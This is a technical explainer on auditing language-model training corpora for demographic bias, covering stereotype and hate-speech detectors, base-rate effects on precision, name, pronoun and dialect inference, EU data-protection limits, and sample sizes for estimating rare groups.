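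A regard classifier also misses favorable stereotypes, since it counts "Asians are good at math" as positive. Görge and colleagues look for stereotypes directly. Their software takes the sentences that contain a word from their lists and uses a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to flag those that might contain a stereotype. They tuned this step to miss as little as possible. A second step uses each flagged sentence's wording to score how strongly it expresses the stereotype, and marks it for removal if the score exceeds a threshold. This method addresses a narrower question than regard classification does, and an auditor could reasonably run both.

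### Association scores and balancing

With passages labeled by group, an auditor can look for words that are unusually common around one of them. A standard measure is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word w appears in passages about a group g with how often it appears in all passages:

PMI(w, g) = log₂ [P(w | g) / P(w)]

If "poor" appears in 2 percent of the passages about a group and in 0.5 percent of all passages, the ratio is 4 and the score is 2. A score of 0 means that the word is no more common than usual. A related score compares two groups directly:

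log₂ [P(w | g₁) / P(w | g₂)]

The second version suits attributes with two obvious groups to compare, such as women and men, but it can miss a word that is unusually common around both. Either formula can also score regard labels instead of words. If 30 percent of the passages about a group are labeled negative, compared with 20 percent of all passages, the ratio is 1.5 and the score is about 0.58.

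Rare words can produce misleadingly high scores. If a group accounts for one passage in a thousand and a misspelled word occurs once in the corpus, in a passage about that group, the ratio is 1,000 and the score is about 10, five times the score for "poor". Auditors should set a minimum count before ranking words.

An auditor still needs to check that a ranking of associated words finds stereotypes and not just topics, because "Paris" will score highly for French people. Udagawa and colleagues compared their associations with SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about people from different countries, and measured recall, the share of the listed stereotypes that the method recovers. This is a sensible test, but recall rises as an auditor accepts more words from the ranking, and it does not account for the irrelevant words among them. A low score may mean that the method missed stereotypes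 in the corpus, or that writers did not express them there.

Udagawa and colleagues also propose balancing the data as a remedy, so that regard is distributed more evenly across groups. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages about each of two groups, and that 20 percent are negative for the first and 40 percent for the second. To bring the second group down to 20 percent by deletion, a developer must remove 250 of its 400 negative passages. This leaves 150 negative passages out of 750, but removes a quarter of the group's text. The developer could instead add or repeat favorable passages, which keeps the existing text but changes how the corpus describes the group.

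Either way, the shares match only according to the classifier. If it wrongly labels some sympathetic accounts of discrimination as negative, balancing will delete those too. Udagawa and colleagues did not retrain a model on the balanced data, so it is also unclear whether balancing changes how a model behaves.

### Detecting bias against a group

Some detectors classify a text directly, without the separate steps. The broadest test of this approach is the benchmark of 46,781 English texts that Majumdar and colleagues built from their twelve datasets. A detector must classify each text as biased or not and, if it is biased, identify which of the nine categories it targets. About 70 percent of the texts are biased.

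The benchmark's notion of bias differs from both mention and regard. The instructions to the models list "The woman is cooking" as an example of bias because it repeats a stereotype about gender roles, although it is not negative about the woman. The benchmark counts a complaint that people "think every black person is a criminal" as unbiased because the writer is objecting to the stereotype. A statement that a Hispanic professor is a legal citizen also counts as unbiased. A perfect detector would therefore not flag most ordinary mentions of a group, so its output cannot show how often a corpus mentions that group.

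Majumdar and colleagues compared two ways of building a detector. In the first, they gave a general-purpose language model a written policy and asked it to classify the text, sometimes after showing it five or ten similar texts with the right answers. In the second, they fine-tuned smaller models on labeled examples from the benchmark. The training for the fine-tuned models below gave rarer categories more weight.

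| Detector | Unbiased texts wrongly flagged | Biased texts missed | All targets exactly right | Milliseconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, ten examples | 18.6% | 35.9% | 48.6% | 371 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 52.7% | 15.3% | 27.5% | 545 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples | 55.7% | 4.6% | 64.8% | 591 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 32.8% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 13 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 22.5% | 4.7% | 83.4% | 102 |

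Llama Guard, which Meta built to screen conversations with chatbots, missed more than a third of the biased texts. It did well on hateful language but poorly on stereotypes, and it detected no bias in a set of sentences linking gender to occupations. When given examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught nearly all the biased texts, but it also flagged more than half of the unbiased ones. The fine-tuned models missed about as few biased texts as the 70-billion-parameter model, raised far fewer false alarms, and ran much faster.

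The fine-tuned models had an advantage, however, because the test texts came from the same twelve datasets as their training texts. Majumdar and colleagues removed test texts that closely resembled training texts, but a model could still learn a dataset's style. Several of the datasets consist of sentences built from templates, and DeBERTa scored 100 on two of the twelve. Its F1 score for separating biased from unbiased texts was 85 on RedditBias, which comes from online comments, and 77 on StereoSet. Scores on ordinary web pages could well be lower.

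The errors also fell unevenly across the nine categories. The share of missed texts differed between the best and worst categories by 21 percentage points for DeBERTa and by 60 points for the smallest Llama model given no examples. Detection was consistently weaker for nationality and physical appearance than for the other categories.

The models more often missed texts that target two categories at once. Majumdar and colleagues compared the share missed among these texts with the share missed among texts that target only one of the two categories, and took the larger difference. For gender and race, the gap was 31 points for the fine-tuned DeBERTa and 9 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model prompted with ten examples. For gender and sexual orientation, the gaps were 28 and 16 points. An audit that relies on a fine-tuned detector may therefore undercount, for example, hostility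 toward Black women, even if its separate figures for race and gender look sound. The prompted model handles these texts better but produces many more false alarms.

### When biased text is rare

The benchmark contains far more biased text than any real corpus does, and this changes what a flag means. DeBERTa's recall was 0.953 and its false positive rate was 0.225. If π is the prevalence of biased text, precision is

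precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

With 70 percent of texts biased, as in the benchmark, the formula gives a precision of 0.667 / (0.667 + 0.068), or about 91 percent. If only 1 percent of a corpus of 100,000 texts is biased, the detector flags 953 of the 1,000 biased texts and 22,275 of the 99,000 unbiased ones. Precision falls to 953 out of 23,228, or about 4 percent, although the detector's error rates are the same. An auditor who treated the share of flagged texts as the share of biased texts would report 23 percent instead of 1 percent.

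At that prevalence, the detector would need a false positive rate below 1 percent to reach even 50 percent precision. Its false positive rate on web pages may well be lower than 22.5 percent, because many of the benchmark's unbiased texts mention a group and are harder to classify than a recipe or a product page. Searching for identity terms first also raises precision. If 10 percent of the texts that contain such a term are biased, the same detector reaches a precision of 32 percent.

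In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in real data. They drew random samples from all tweets posted on September 21, 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each of the 240,000 sampled tweets. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful. They then ran public hate-speech detectors on the sample and measured average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds. Average precision was 87.2 percent on short sentences written to test detectors, 40 percent on existing academic datasets, and 9.4 percent on the random tweets.

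Part of that drop comes from the rarity of hateful tweets, since a detector that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision equal to their prevalence, or 0.7 percent. But the detectors also mistook two kinds of text that are common in web corpora for hate speech. Nearly a third of the tweets they ranked as most hateful were merely offensive, with insults or swearing that did not target a group, and others quoted hateful remarks to report or criticize them.

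Processing C4's 365 million documents one at a time would take about 55 days at RoBERTa-base's speed of 13 milliseconds per document. It would take 6.8 years at 590 milliseconds, roughly the speed of the large Llama model with ten examples. DeBERTa, which raises fewer false alarms than RoBERTa-base, would take about 14 months. Dividing the work among 100 machines would cut the RoBERTa-base job to 13 hours and the Llama job to 25 days, but the Llama job would still use about 45 times as much machine time, and cost about 45 times as much if the machines cost the same. Long documents would add to these times, because the fine-tuned models read at most 512 tokens at once.

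It usually makes sense to start with the step that uses the least compute. A keyword search discards most of the corpus, a small classifier removes the matches that do not refer to people, and the large model then either labels only the remaining matches or supplies training data for another small classifier.

### Whether newer models make the same errors

Majumdar and colleagues tested models that were already old by late 2026, and newer ones do much better on tests of this kind. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, asked four current models to identify hate speech in HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test sentences. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences classified correctly, was between 0.953 and 0.966. DeBERTa's balanced accuracy on the Majumdar benchmark works out to 0.864, though the two tests differ in difficulty.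 Even with the newer models, precision is still low when hateful text is rare. If 1 percent of texts are hateful, a detector that correctly classifies 96 percent of both hateful and harmless texts has a precision of only about 20 percent.

High overall accuracy can also hide differences between groups. HateCheck includes 421 sentence templates, each with seven versions that differ only in the group named. For each hateful template, Wang and Song compared a model's error on one group with its average error on the other six. Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. If a corpus contained 10,000 hateful passages about women and 10,000 about another group, a model with a gap the size of Hy4's would find about 800 fewer of the passages about women.

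The models' explanations suggest why they made these errors. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as hostility toward a group. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but they show that it applied its stated standard inconsistently.

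Wang and Song tested whether a better definition would help by adding HateCheck's own to the prompt. It lists sex as a protected characteristic but does not mention immigrants. The gaps for women fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, though neither change was statistically significant. Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because its responses now included the explanation that immigrants were not on the list. Auditors who put a definition in a prompt should name every group they want covered.

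False alarms followed a different pattern. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. Most of the difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical templates, because the model was mainly flagging reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The comparison makes the model look less biased, but an audit that used it would still overstate hostility toward the groups that use reclaimed slurs, since these slurs are also unevenly distributed in real text.

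Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found differences between groups in a wider set of models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave nine models 5,990 social media comments that people had already rated on ten questions, from how respectful a comment was to whether it called for genocide. Their statistical model treats each rating as the result of several separate influences:

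log-odds of the more hateful rating = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that rating − adjustment for the group targeted

Here, a severe rater is one who needs more evidence before calling something hateful. The last term should be zero if a model treats every group alike. Of the 126 terms, one for each combination of nine models and 14 groups, 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than expected, and they generally rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily than expected. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally did so less readily than expected and the less capable ones more readily.

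The model is compared with human raters, whose own judgments may vary between groups, so a significant term does not prove that the model is wrong. It does mean that replacing human annotators with a model would change the ranking of groups. The order of the questions also affects the ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to give hateful ratings. Those four scored lowest on a general index of capability.

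Older detectors can err in the opposite direction. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested Google's Perspective tool on text written by language models. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one whose speaker was glad to be gay, for a precision of about 15 percent. An auditor using Perspective would probably overestimate hostility toward gay people, while one using a recent language model might underestimate it.

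A model's labels can also depend on who seems to have written the text or whom it names. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collected more than four million judgments from 19 models. The gaps were small when two short biographies differed only in a first name. Texts with names common among Black Americans were 1.2 percentage points more likely to be labeled "aggressive" than texts with names common among white Americans. Dialect had much larger effects. When Törnberg rewrote the same message in African American English, the models were 9 points more likely to call it toxic and 15 points more likely to call it angry. The dialect experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, but the direction was nearly the same in all 19 models. Regard scores for text in that dialect need special care, because a corpus could seem to contain more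 hostile writing when it only contains more African American English.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), by contrast, compared a model's labels with those of individual human annotators in three datasets and found no significant difference in error between demographic groups of annotators in any of 21 tests. This suggests that the model predicted the judgments of, say, men and women about equally well, but it does not show that the model was equally accurate on passages about men and women.

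There is less evidence from other languages. *ParsHate* (2026) compared GPT-5 with a fine-tuned Llama 3 model on Persian text. Implicit hate, which a writer suggests without stating openly, made up 7 percent of the hateful texts but 31 percent of those that Llama missed and 22 percent of those that GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 mistook harmless metaphors for hate more often than Llama did. An auditor who switched models would therefore find a different amount of hateful text, and different kinds of writing would be counted as hateful.

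Published error rates are a poor guide to a new corpus because the size and even the direction of the errors depend on the model, prompt, group and language. Auditors need people to label a sample from the corpus itself, with enough passages about each group to measure that group's errors separately. They can also use this sample to correct the totals for the detector's errors.

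## Finding groups through pronouns, names and dialect

A reader of the sentence "Maria finished her shift and drove home" will assume that Maria is a woman and may guess that her family speaks Spanish or Italian. A search for identity terms misses the sentence because it contains no word such as "woman" or "Hispanic". To include such text, auditors have to rely on indirect evidence. Pronouns and names give clues about the person mentioned, while dialect gives clues about the writer or speaker.

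### Pronouns

Pronouns are the easiest evidence of gender to collect in English text, since an auditor can count a handful of words in one pass through the corpus. In 2023, Meta counted them in the pretraining data for Llama 2. Of the documents that contained any of the pronouns on its list, 51 percent had a form of "he", 28 percent had a form of "she", and 86 percent had a form of "they". The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one document can contain several pronouns.

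Neither documents nor pronouns correspond one to one with people, so these figures do not mean that the data mentions nearly two men for every woman. To count people, an auditor needs coreference resolution software, which links each pronoun to the person it refers to but also makes errors.

"Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so a text with 100 sentences like "I saw her" and 100 like "her car" has 200 instances of "her", while the same text about men has 100 of "him" and 100 of "his". An auditor should therefore compare "she" with "he", or all the feminine forms with all the masculine ones. Some matches will not refer to a particular woman or man. Writers call ships and storms "she", and older laws and textbooks use "he" for anyone ("each citizen shall cast his vote"). This use of "he" inflates the count for men in a corpus with many old books.

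Singular "they" is much harder to interpret. In "Someone left their umbrella", the writer doesn't know the person's gender. In "Alex said they were tired", Alex may be non-binary, the writer may not want to state Alex's gender, or "they" may mean Alex and a friend. Most uses of "they" are plural, and references to a non-binary person are probably so rare that even an accurate classifier would return mostly false positives.

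Newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze" have fewer meanings in English, but they are so rare that irrelevant matches can outnumber genuine uses. "Ze" is also a common Dutch pronoun, and some pages only list the newer pronouns or argue about them. A person's gender cannot be reliably inferred from a pronoun, since some non-binary people use "she" or "he". It is safer to report counts of pronouns than to convert them into counts of women, men and non-binary people.

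Pronouns in translated pages may reflect the translator's guess. Finnish and Turkish use one pronoun for everyone, so anyone translating from them into English has to choose "he", "she" or "they".

### Names

Name-based methods start from a table of how often people in each group have a given name, usually from a census or birth register. The probability that a person with name n belongs to group g is

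P(g | n) = P(n | g) × P(g) / P(n)

where P(n | g) is the share of the group with that name, P(g) is the group's share of the population, and P(n) is the share of the whole population with that name. Both the table and the population have to suit the text. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. If a corpus mentions 1,000 people called Andrea and 300 are Italian men, an auditor with an American table will classify all 300 as women.

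Surnames give weaker evidence about race in the United States, because Black and white Americans share so many of them. In the 2010 census, about 71 percent of people named Smith were white and 23 percent were Black. An auditor who assigns each person to the most likely group will count 1,000 Smiths as white, although about 230 of them are probably Black. Few common surnames belong mostly to Black Americans (Washington, at about 88 percent, is an exception), so this rule undercounts Black people in general.

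Adding up the probabilities avoids that error. The 1,000 Smiths then count as 710 white people and 230 Black people, with the rest in other groups. However, the auditor still can't tell which passages are about Black people, and so can't measure how writers describe them. The totals are also right only if the people in the text resemble those in the census, so they would be badly wrong for a collection of hip hop reviews.

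In 2023, Lockhart, King and Munsch tested several name-based tools against the self-descriptions of 19,924 authors in sociology, economics and communication. The tools made more errors for some demographic groups than for others. A tool can therefore have high overall accuracy but a high error rate for the group an audit is about.

Researchers disagree about whether to use these methods. Critics object that a name reflects the parents' choice, not how a person identifies, and that most tools allow only two genders. The people classified have not agreed to be, and they usually can't correct the result. The argument for the methods is that writers rarely state the race or gender of people in majorities, so an auditor who uses only identity terms misses most of the text about them. Name statistics give at least a rough idea of that text.

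The strength of the objections depends on what the auditor claims. A language model can learn to associate a name with hostile words regardless of the race of the people who have it. An audit can therefore report how writers describe people with names that are common among Black Americans, without asserting that any of those people is Black. The objections are stronger against an audit that labels individuals, and stronger still if it publishes the labels.

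### Looking people up

For well-known people, an auditor can look up demographic attributes instead of guessing them. Entity linking matches a name in a text to a database entry, which may give the person's gender, birthplace and occupation. Stranisci and Hardmeier used this method to study whom filters remove from web text. They built the People Dataset, which has 10.8 million entries, from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and added information from CaLiGraph, a database derived from Wikipedia's categories.

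They then drew five samples from the Common Crawl snapshot of August 2024, with an average of 102,820 English documents each, and linked names in four steps:

1. The language software spaCy marked every string that looked like a person's name.
2. A query to Wikipedia returned page titles for each name, and a set of rules discarded names that differed too much from the titles.
3. The remaining titles led to the corresponding Wikidata identifiers.
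4. Stranisci and Hardmeier kept only the identifiers that appeared in the People Dataset.

The results were sorted by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The samples contained an average of 128,025 linked mentions.

| Group | Mentions per sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western men | 85,276 | 66.6% |
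| Western women | 22,185 | 17.3% |
| Post-colonial men | 15,272 | 11.9% |
| Post-colonial women | 5,292 | 4.1% |

Women account for 21 percent of mentions of Westerners and 26 percent of mentions of post-colonial people. The five samples gave nearly identical results, with no statistically detectable difference (p = 0.99). The measurement is therefore stable, but it may still be biased, because every sample went through the same four steps.

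The main source of bias is the reference data. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that Wikipedia and CaLiGraph cover more men than women and more Westerners than post-colonial people. Wikidata, which supplies the basic entries, is closely tied to Wikipedia, so it probably has similar gaps. Suppose a corpus mentions Western men and post-colonial women 1,000 times each, and the database covers 60 percent of the mentions of the men and 30 percent of the mentions of the women. The audit will find 600 mentions of the men and 300 of the women, a two-to-one gap that does not exist in the text. To correct for this, people would have to read a sample and record the gender and origin of everyone named, including those the database lacks.

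Even with perfect coverage of Wikipedia, the method would describe mostly public figures. Acting is among the most frequent occupations in all four groups, and writing and politics are near the top in three. A nurse in a local news story will usually have no Wikipedia entry. If she shares her name with a celebrity, the lookup may link her to the celebrity, because the published steps compare names with page titles and do not check whether the passage fits the article.

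The categories are also coarse. A rule based on birthplace alone would classify George Orwell, who was born in India, as post-colonial. The study may be hard to repeat exactly, because the paper refers to spaCy's "largest" model but its footnote names the small one, which would probably miss more names.

Stranisci and Hardmeier chose this approach because they preferred precision to recall. The approach suits their comparison of what a filter keeps and removes, since the same gaps affect the text before and after filtering. It is less suited to estimating what share of a corpus is about women.

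### How the dialect classifier works

The most widely used tool for finding African American Language, also called African American English, is the classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor released in 2016. Dodge and colleagues used it for their dialect figures on C4. To build it, Blodgett and colleagues started from about 60 million geotagged tweets and looked up the racial and ethnic makeup of the neighborhoods where each user tweeted. No one labeled the tweets by dialect, and the researchers did not know any user's race.

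They assumed that each tweet mixes words from four vocabularies, aligned with the census categories for African American, Hispanic, Asian and white residents. They used the neighborhood's makeup as a first estimate of the mix. A fitting procedure then adjusted the word frequencies in each vocabulary and the mix in each tweet until the two together accounted well for the words in the tweets. Afterward, they checked that text the model aligned with African Americans had features that linguists had documented in the dialect.

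New text usually comes without a location, so the classifier estimates its mix of vocabularies from the words alone. Suppose a word makes up 6 in 10,000 words of the African American vocabulary and 2 in 10,000 of the white one. If those two vocabularies start with equal weight, and the other two are ignored, the African American vocabulary gets 6 / (6 + 2), or 75 percent, of the credit. If its credit for the four words of a short text is 75, 75, 60 and 30 percent, the text's score is the average, 0.60. The classifier then uses the averages as the new weights and repeats the calculation until the score stops changing.

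This score is closer to a share of words, although researchers usually call it a probability. A score of 0.95 means that nearly all the words the classifier recognizes are typical of one vocabulary, not that there is a 95 percent chance that the text is in African American Language. The classifier also ignores word order, so it can barely detect grammar. A linguist would recognize "He at home" by the missing "is", but the classifier uses only the words "he", "at" and "home".

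### African American Language in twelve corpora

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) ran the classifier on 12 mainly English corpora. It counted a document as African American Language if that label scored higher than the other three. It used samples of 250 gigabytes for the four largest corpora, and left out the parts of The Pile and RedPajama that are unavailable because of copyright.

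| Corpus | Documents examined | Classified as African American Language | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 176 million | 684,099 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 395 million | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
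| OpenWebText | 8 million | 2,684 | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 165 million | 53,937 | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 38 million | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 238 million | 317,178 | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 105 million | 11,673 | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

For two of the sampled corpora, the published share does not match the counts. Dividing the number of classified documents by the sample size gives 0.39 percent for RedPajama-v2 and 0.13 percent for Olmo-mix. The second figure would move Olmo-mix from near the bottom of the table to near the top, so its rank is uncertain. The extremes still make sense, because RedPajama-v2 has had little filtering and FineWeb-Edu keeps only educational text. Deas and colleagues included FineWeb-Edu as a baseline for that reason.

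Deas and colleagues conclude that every corpus underrepresents the dialect relative to the US population. The shares are tiny, but population is a poor benchmark because many African Americans do not speak the dialect or seldom write it, and some other people use it. Nobody knows what share of English web pages is in the dialect before developers filter them.

### What human readers found

To check the classifier, Deas and colleagues recruited three native speakers of African American Language who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics. Together, the annotators rated 1,054 texts from C4 on two four-point scales. The first was for whether a human seemed to have written the text, and the second was for whether any part of it had features or terms of the dialect, even if they sounded unnatural. After the researchers reduced the scales to yes or no, agreement between annotators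 (kappa) was 0.58 for the first question and 0.75 for the second, based on only about 40 texts per pair of annotators.

The annotators confirmed fewer texts as the classifier's score rose. The last column is the number of C4 documents in each band multiplied by the share the annotators confirmed.

| Classifier score | C4 documents | Confirmed by annotators | Estimated confirmed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
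| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% | 18,743 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% | 4,687 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% | 1,585 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% | 285 |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% | 28 |
| Total | 60,204 | 42.1% | 25,328 |

Many of the rejected texts were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. These may score so highly because a list of rappers and song titles can consist almost entirely of words that were common in tweets from Black neighborhoods, whereas an ordinary paragraph dilutes its distinctive words with "the", "and" and "of".

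In C4, raising the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would discard nearly all of the genuine text and leave a less accurate collection. The annotators would confirm about 42 percent of the documents at 0.5 (25,300 of 60,204), but only about 30 percent of the 1,042 left at 0.8. Raising the threshold is the usual remedy for false positives, and earlier studies often required a score of 0.8.

The researchers deliberately oversampled high-scoring texts, so the estimated confirmation rate of 42 percent weights each score band by its number of documents. The band from 0.5 to 0.6 holds 70 percent of the documents, but they planned to draw only 10 percent of the judged texts from it and 45 percent from texts scoring 0.8 or more. Without the weighting, the planned sample would give a confirmation rate of about 34 percent.

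The weighted figure is still rough. It depends mainly on about 105 texts judged in the lowest band, where sampling error alone could shift the rate by about 10 points in either direction. A quarter of the texts in the planned sample also came from documents that C4's blocklist removes. Annotators found the dialect more often in those documents, so the band rates may be too high for C4 itself. Most texts also had only one reader.

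A larger gap is that annotators saw none of the C4 documents that scored below 0.5. These make up about 220,000 of the 280,604 in the prevalence table, because a label can rank first among four with a much lower score. The confirmed total would stay near 25,300 documents (0.007 percent of C4) if none of them contains the dialect, and rise to about 246,000 (0.067 percent) if all of them do. The published figure of 0.07 percent is close to the top of that range.

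The true prevalence could also be higher than either figure, because the annotators did not check documents that the classifier had assigned to another group. The study therefore gives useful evidence on the classifier's precision but none on its recall. The classifier would probably assign a long novel with a few pages of dialogue in the dialect to another group. If one in 10,000 of C4's other documents contained such a passage, that would add about 36,500 documents, more than the 25,300 estimated from the judged bands.

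### Lyrics, imitation and machine-made text

A text can contain confirmed features of the dialect without being natural language. Annotators judged 51 percent of the C4 texts with such features unlikely to be by a native speaker, and they thought 70 percent of those were not written by a human. Human imitation therefore accounts for about 15 percent of the texts with features. Examples include a corporate account that urged readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below" and forum posts that exaggerated the dialect.

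The 51 percent may include some authentic writing, however. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, annotators judged 21 percent of texts that people had written in the dialect to be unnatural or probably not human-written. If the 51 percent figure is roughly right, native speakers wrote about 12,400 of the 60,204 documents scored 0.5 or more, about one in five.

Song lyrics are another source of unrepresentative text. Deas and colleagues removed capitals and punctuation from a large collection of hip hop lyrics, indexed it with a suffix array, and looked for documents that shared a run of at least eight tokens with it. About 12 percent of the C4 documents classified as African American Language did. Without the blocklist, the figure was nearly 15 percent. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because no collection of lyrics is complete and a match fails if one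 version has "going" and the other "goin". But eight tokens may be only six words, so some matches could be everyday phrases.

Lyrics are genuine uses of African American Language, but a model that learned the dialect mainly from them would learn little about how speakers ask a doctor a question. Text in other language varieties can also be mistaken for African American Language. One text in the study was a Bible passage in Hawaiian Creole, which shares some of its features.

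The annotators also rated 28.9 percent of the C4 texts as inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24.5 percent as reinforcing stereotypes. These figures deserve little weight because agreement between annotators was low. Kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02, no better than chance, for stereotypes. Deas and colleagues deliberately left the terms undefined to collect personal views.

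A second classifier, CGEdit, partly makes up for the first one's failure to account for grammar. It checks for 17 constructions, such as the missing verb in "He at home" and the habitual "be" in "He be driving", which means that he drives regularly. Some common constructions, including plurals without an "s", were very rare in C4. CGEdit is reliable enough to compare large collections but not to label individual texts, so it is better for checking the makeup of a collection than for building one.

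### Legal limits in the European Union

Inferring these attributes can be unlawful as well as inaccurate. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organizations from processing especially sensitive data about identifiable people. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* covers race and ethnicity, health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and other beliefs, politics, union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Disability often counts as health data. Gender and nationality are not on the list, but the GDPR's general rules still apply to them.

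In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish their partners' names. An auditor who infers a named person's ethnicity from a surname therefore can't assume that the guess is exempt. Totals for a whole corpus carry much less risk, but even a keyword search processes sentences about the health or religion of people named in them.

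Article 9 has exceptions, including some for research and for data that people have clearly made public themselves. The EU's AI Act added one in Article 10(5) for finding and correcting bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) analyzes this exception in its original form, which covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. A developer auditing the corpus for a general-purpose language model could not clearly rely on it.

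The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation was published on July 24, 2026 and was to enter into force three days later. The exception now also covers providers and deployers (organizations that use a system) of other AI systems and models, but it does not require them to look for bias.

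The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for a strict and narrow test in January, as the National Law Review reported. Article 4a also sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
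- The organization limits reuse of the data and applies strong privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

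An auditor who relies on Article 4a should therefore try keyword counts before inferring anything about named people, and should publish totals instead of individual labels. A developer can use the exception to examine its own corpus, but the ban on access by other parties prevents the developer from passing sensitive labels to a university or a journalist. Outside researchers who are neither providers nor deployers need another GDPR exception, such as the one for research.

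Lawmakers are still debating changes to the GDPR. A Council of the EU paper lists a proposed new exception to Article 9. In another Council document, member states describe it as covering the development and operation of AI systems. Such an exception would cover much more than bias audits. Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies and could fragment the law.

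EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and would let developers rely on their "legitimate interest" when they train AI on personal data (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Parliament had no position of its own by October 25 (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), and Cornelißen expected one in February 2027. In December 2026, auditors therefore still have to work under the existing Article 9, together with the new Article 4a of the AI Act.

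## Estimating prevalence from a sample

Software can count every occurrence of a word in a corpus, but judging whether a passage refers to a disabled person or is written in African American Language takes much more work. Auditors therefore label a sample and use it to estimate prevalence in the whole corpus.

In a simple random sample, every document has the same chance of selection. The share of sampled documents with some property then differs from the share in the corpus only by chance, and an auditor can calculate how large the difference is likely to be. The calculation assumes that the labels are right, that the auditor picked each document independently, and that the auditor could have picked any document in the corpus. Audits of sensitive attributes often violate all three. Even when the assumptions hold, the chance error can be very large for a small group.

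### Sample size for rare groups

Dodge and colleagues' classifier labeled 0.07 percent of C4 as African American English. If a property is that rare, a random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 50 percent chance (0.9993^1000) of containing no cases. When a sample of n documents contains no cases, the 95 percent upper limit on prevalence is roughly 3/n, which here is 0.3 percent, more than four times the true value.

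For larger samples, the usual 95 percent interval around an estimated prevalence p is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

To get an interval within 10 percent of the true value (between 0.063 and 0.077 percent in this example), an auditor needs

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × 0.10²) ≈ 550,000 documents

| Prevalence | Expected cases in 1,000 documents | Chance of finding none | Documents needed to be within 10% |
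|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | practically zero | 3,500 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 38,000 |
| 0.07% | 0.7 | 50% | 550,000 |
| 0.007% | 0.07 | 93% | 5.5 million |

For rare properties, precision depends almost entirely on how many documents in the sample have the property. About 380 such documents give an interval within 10 percent of the estimate, and halving the interval takes four times as many. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so a sample of 550,000 documents is about as informative for a corpus of three billion documents as for one of 365 million.

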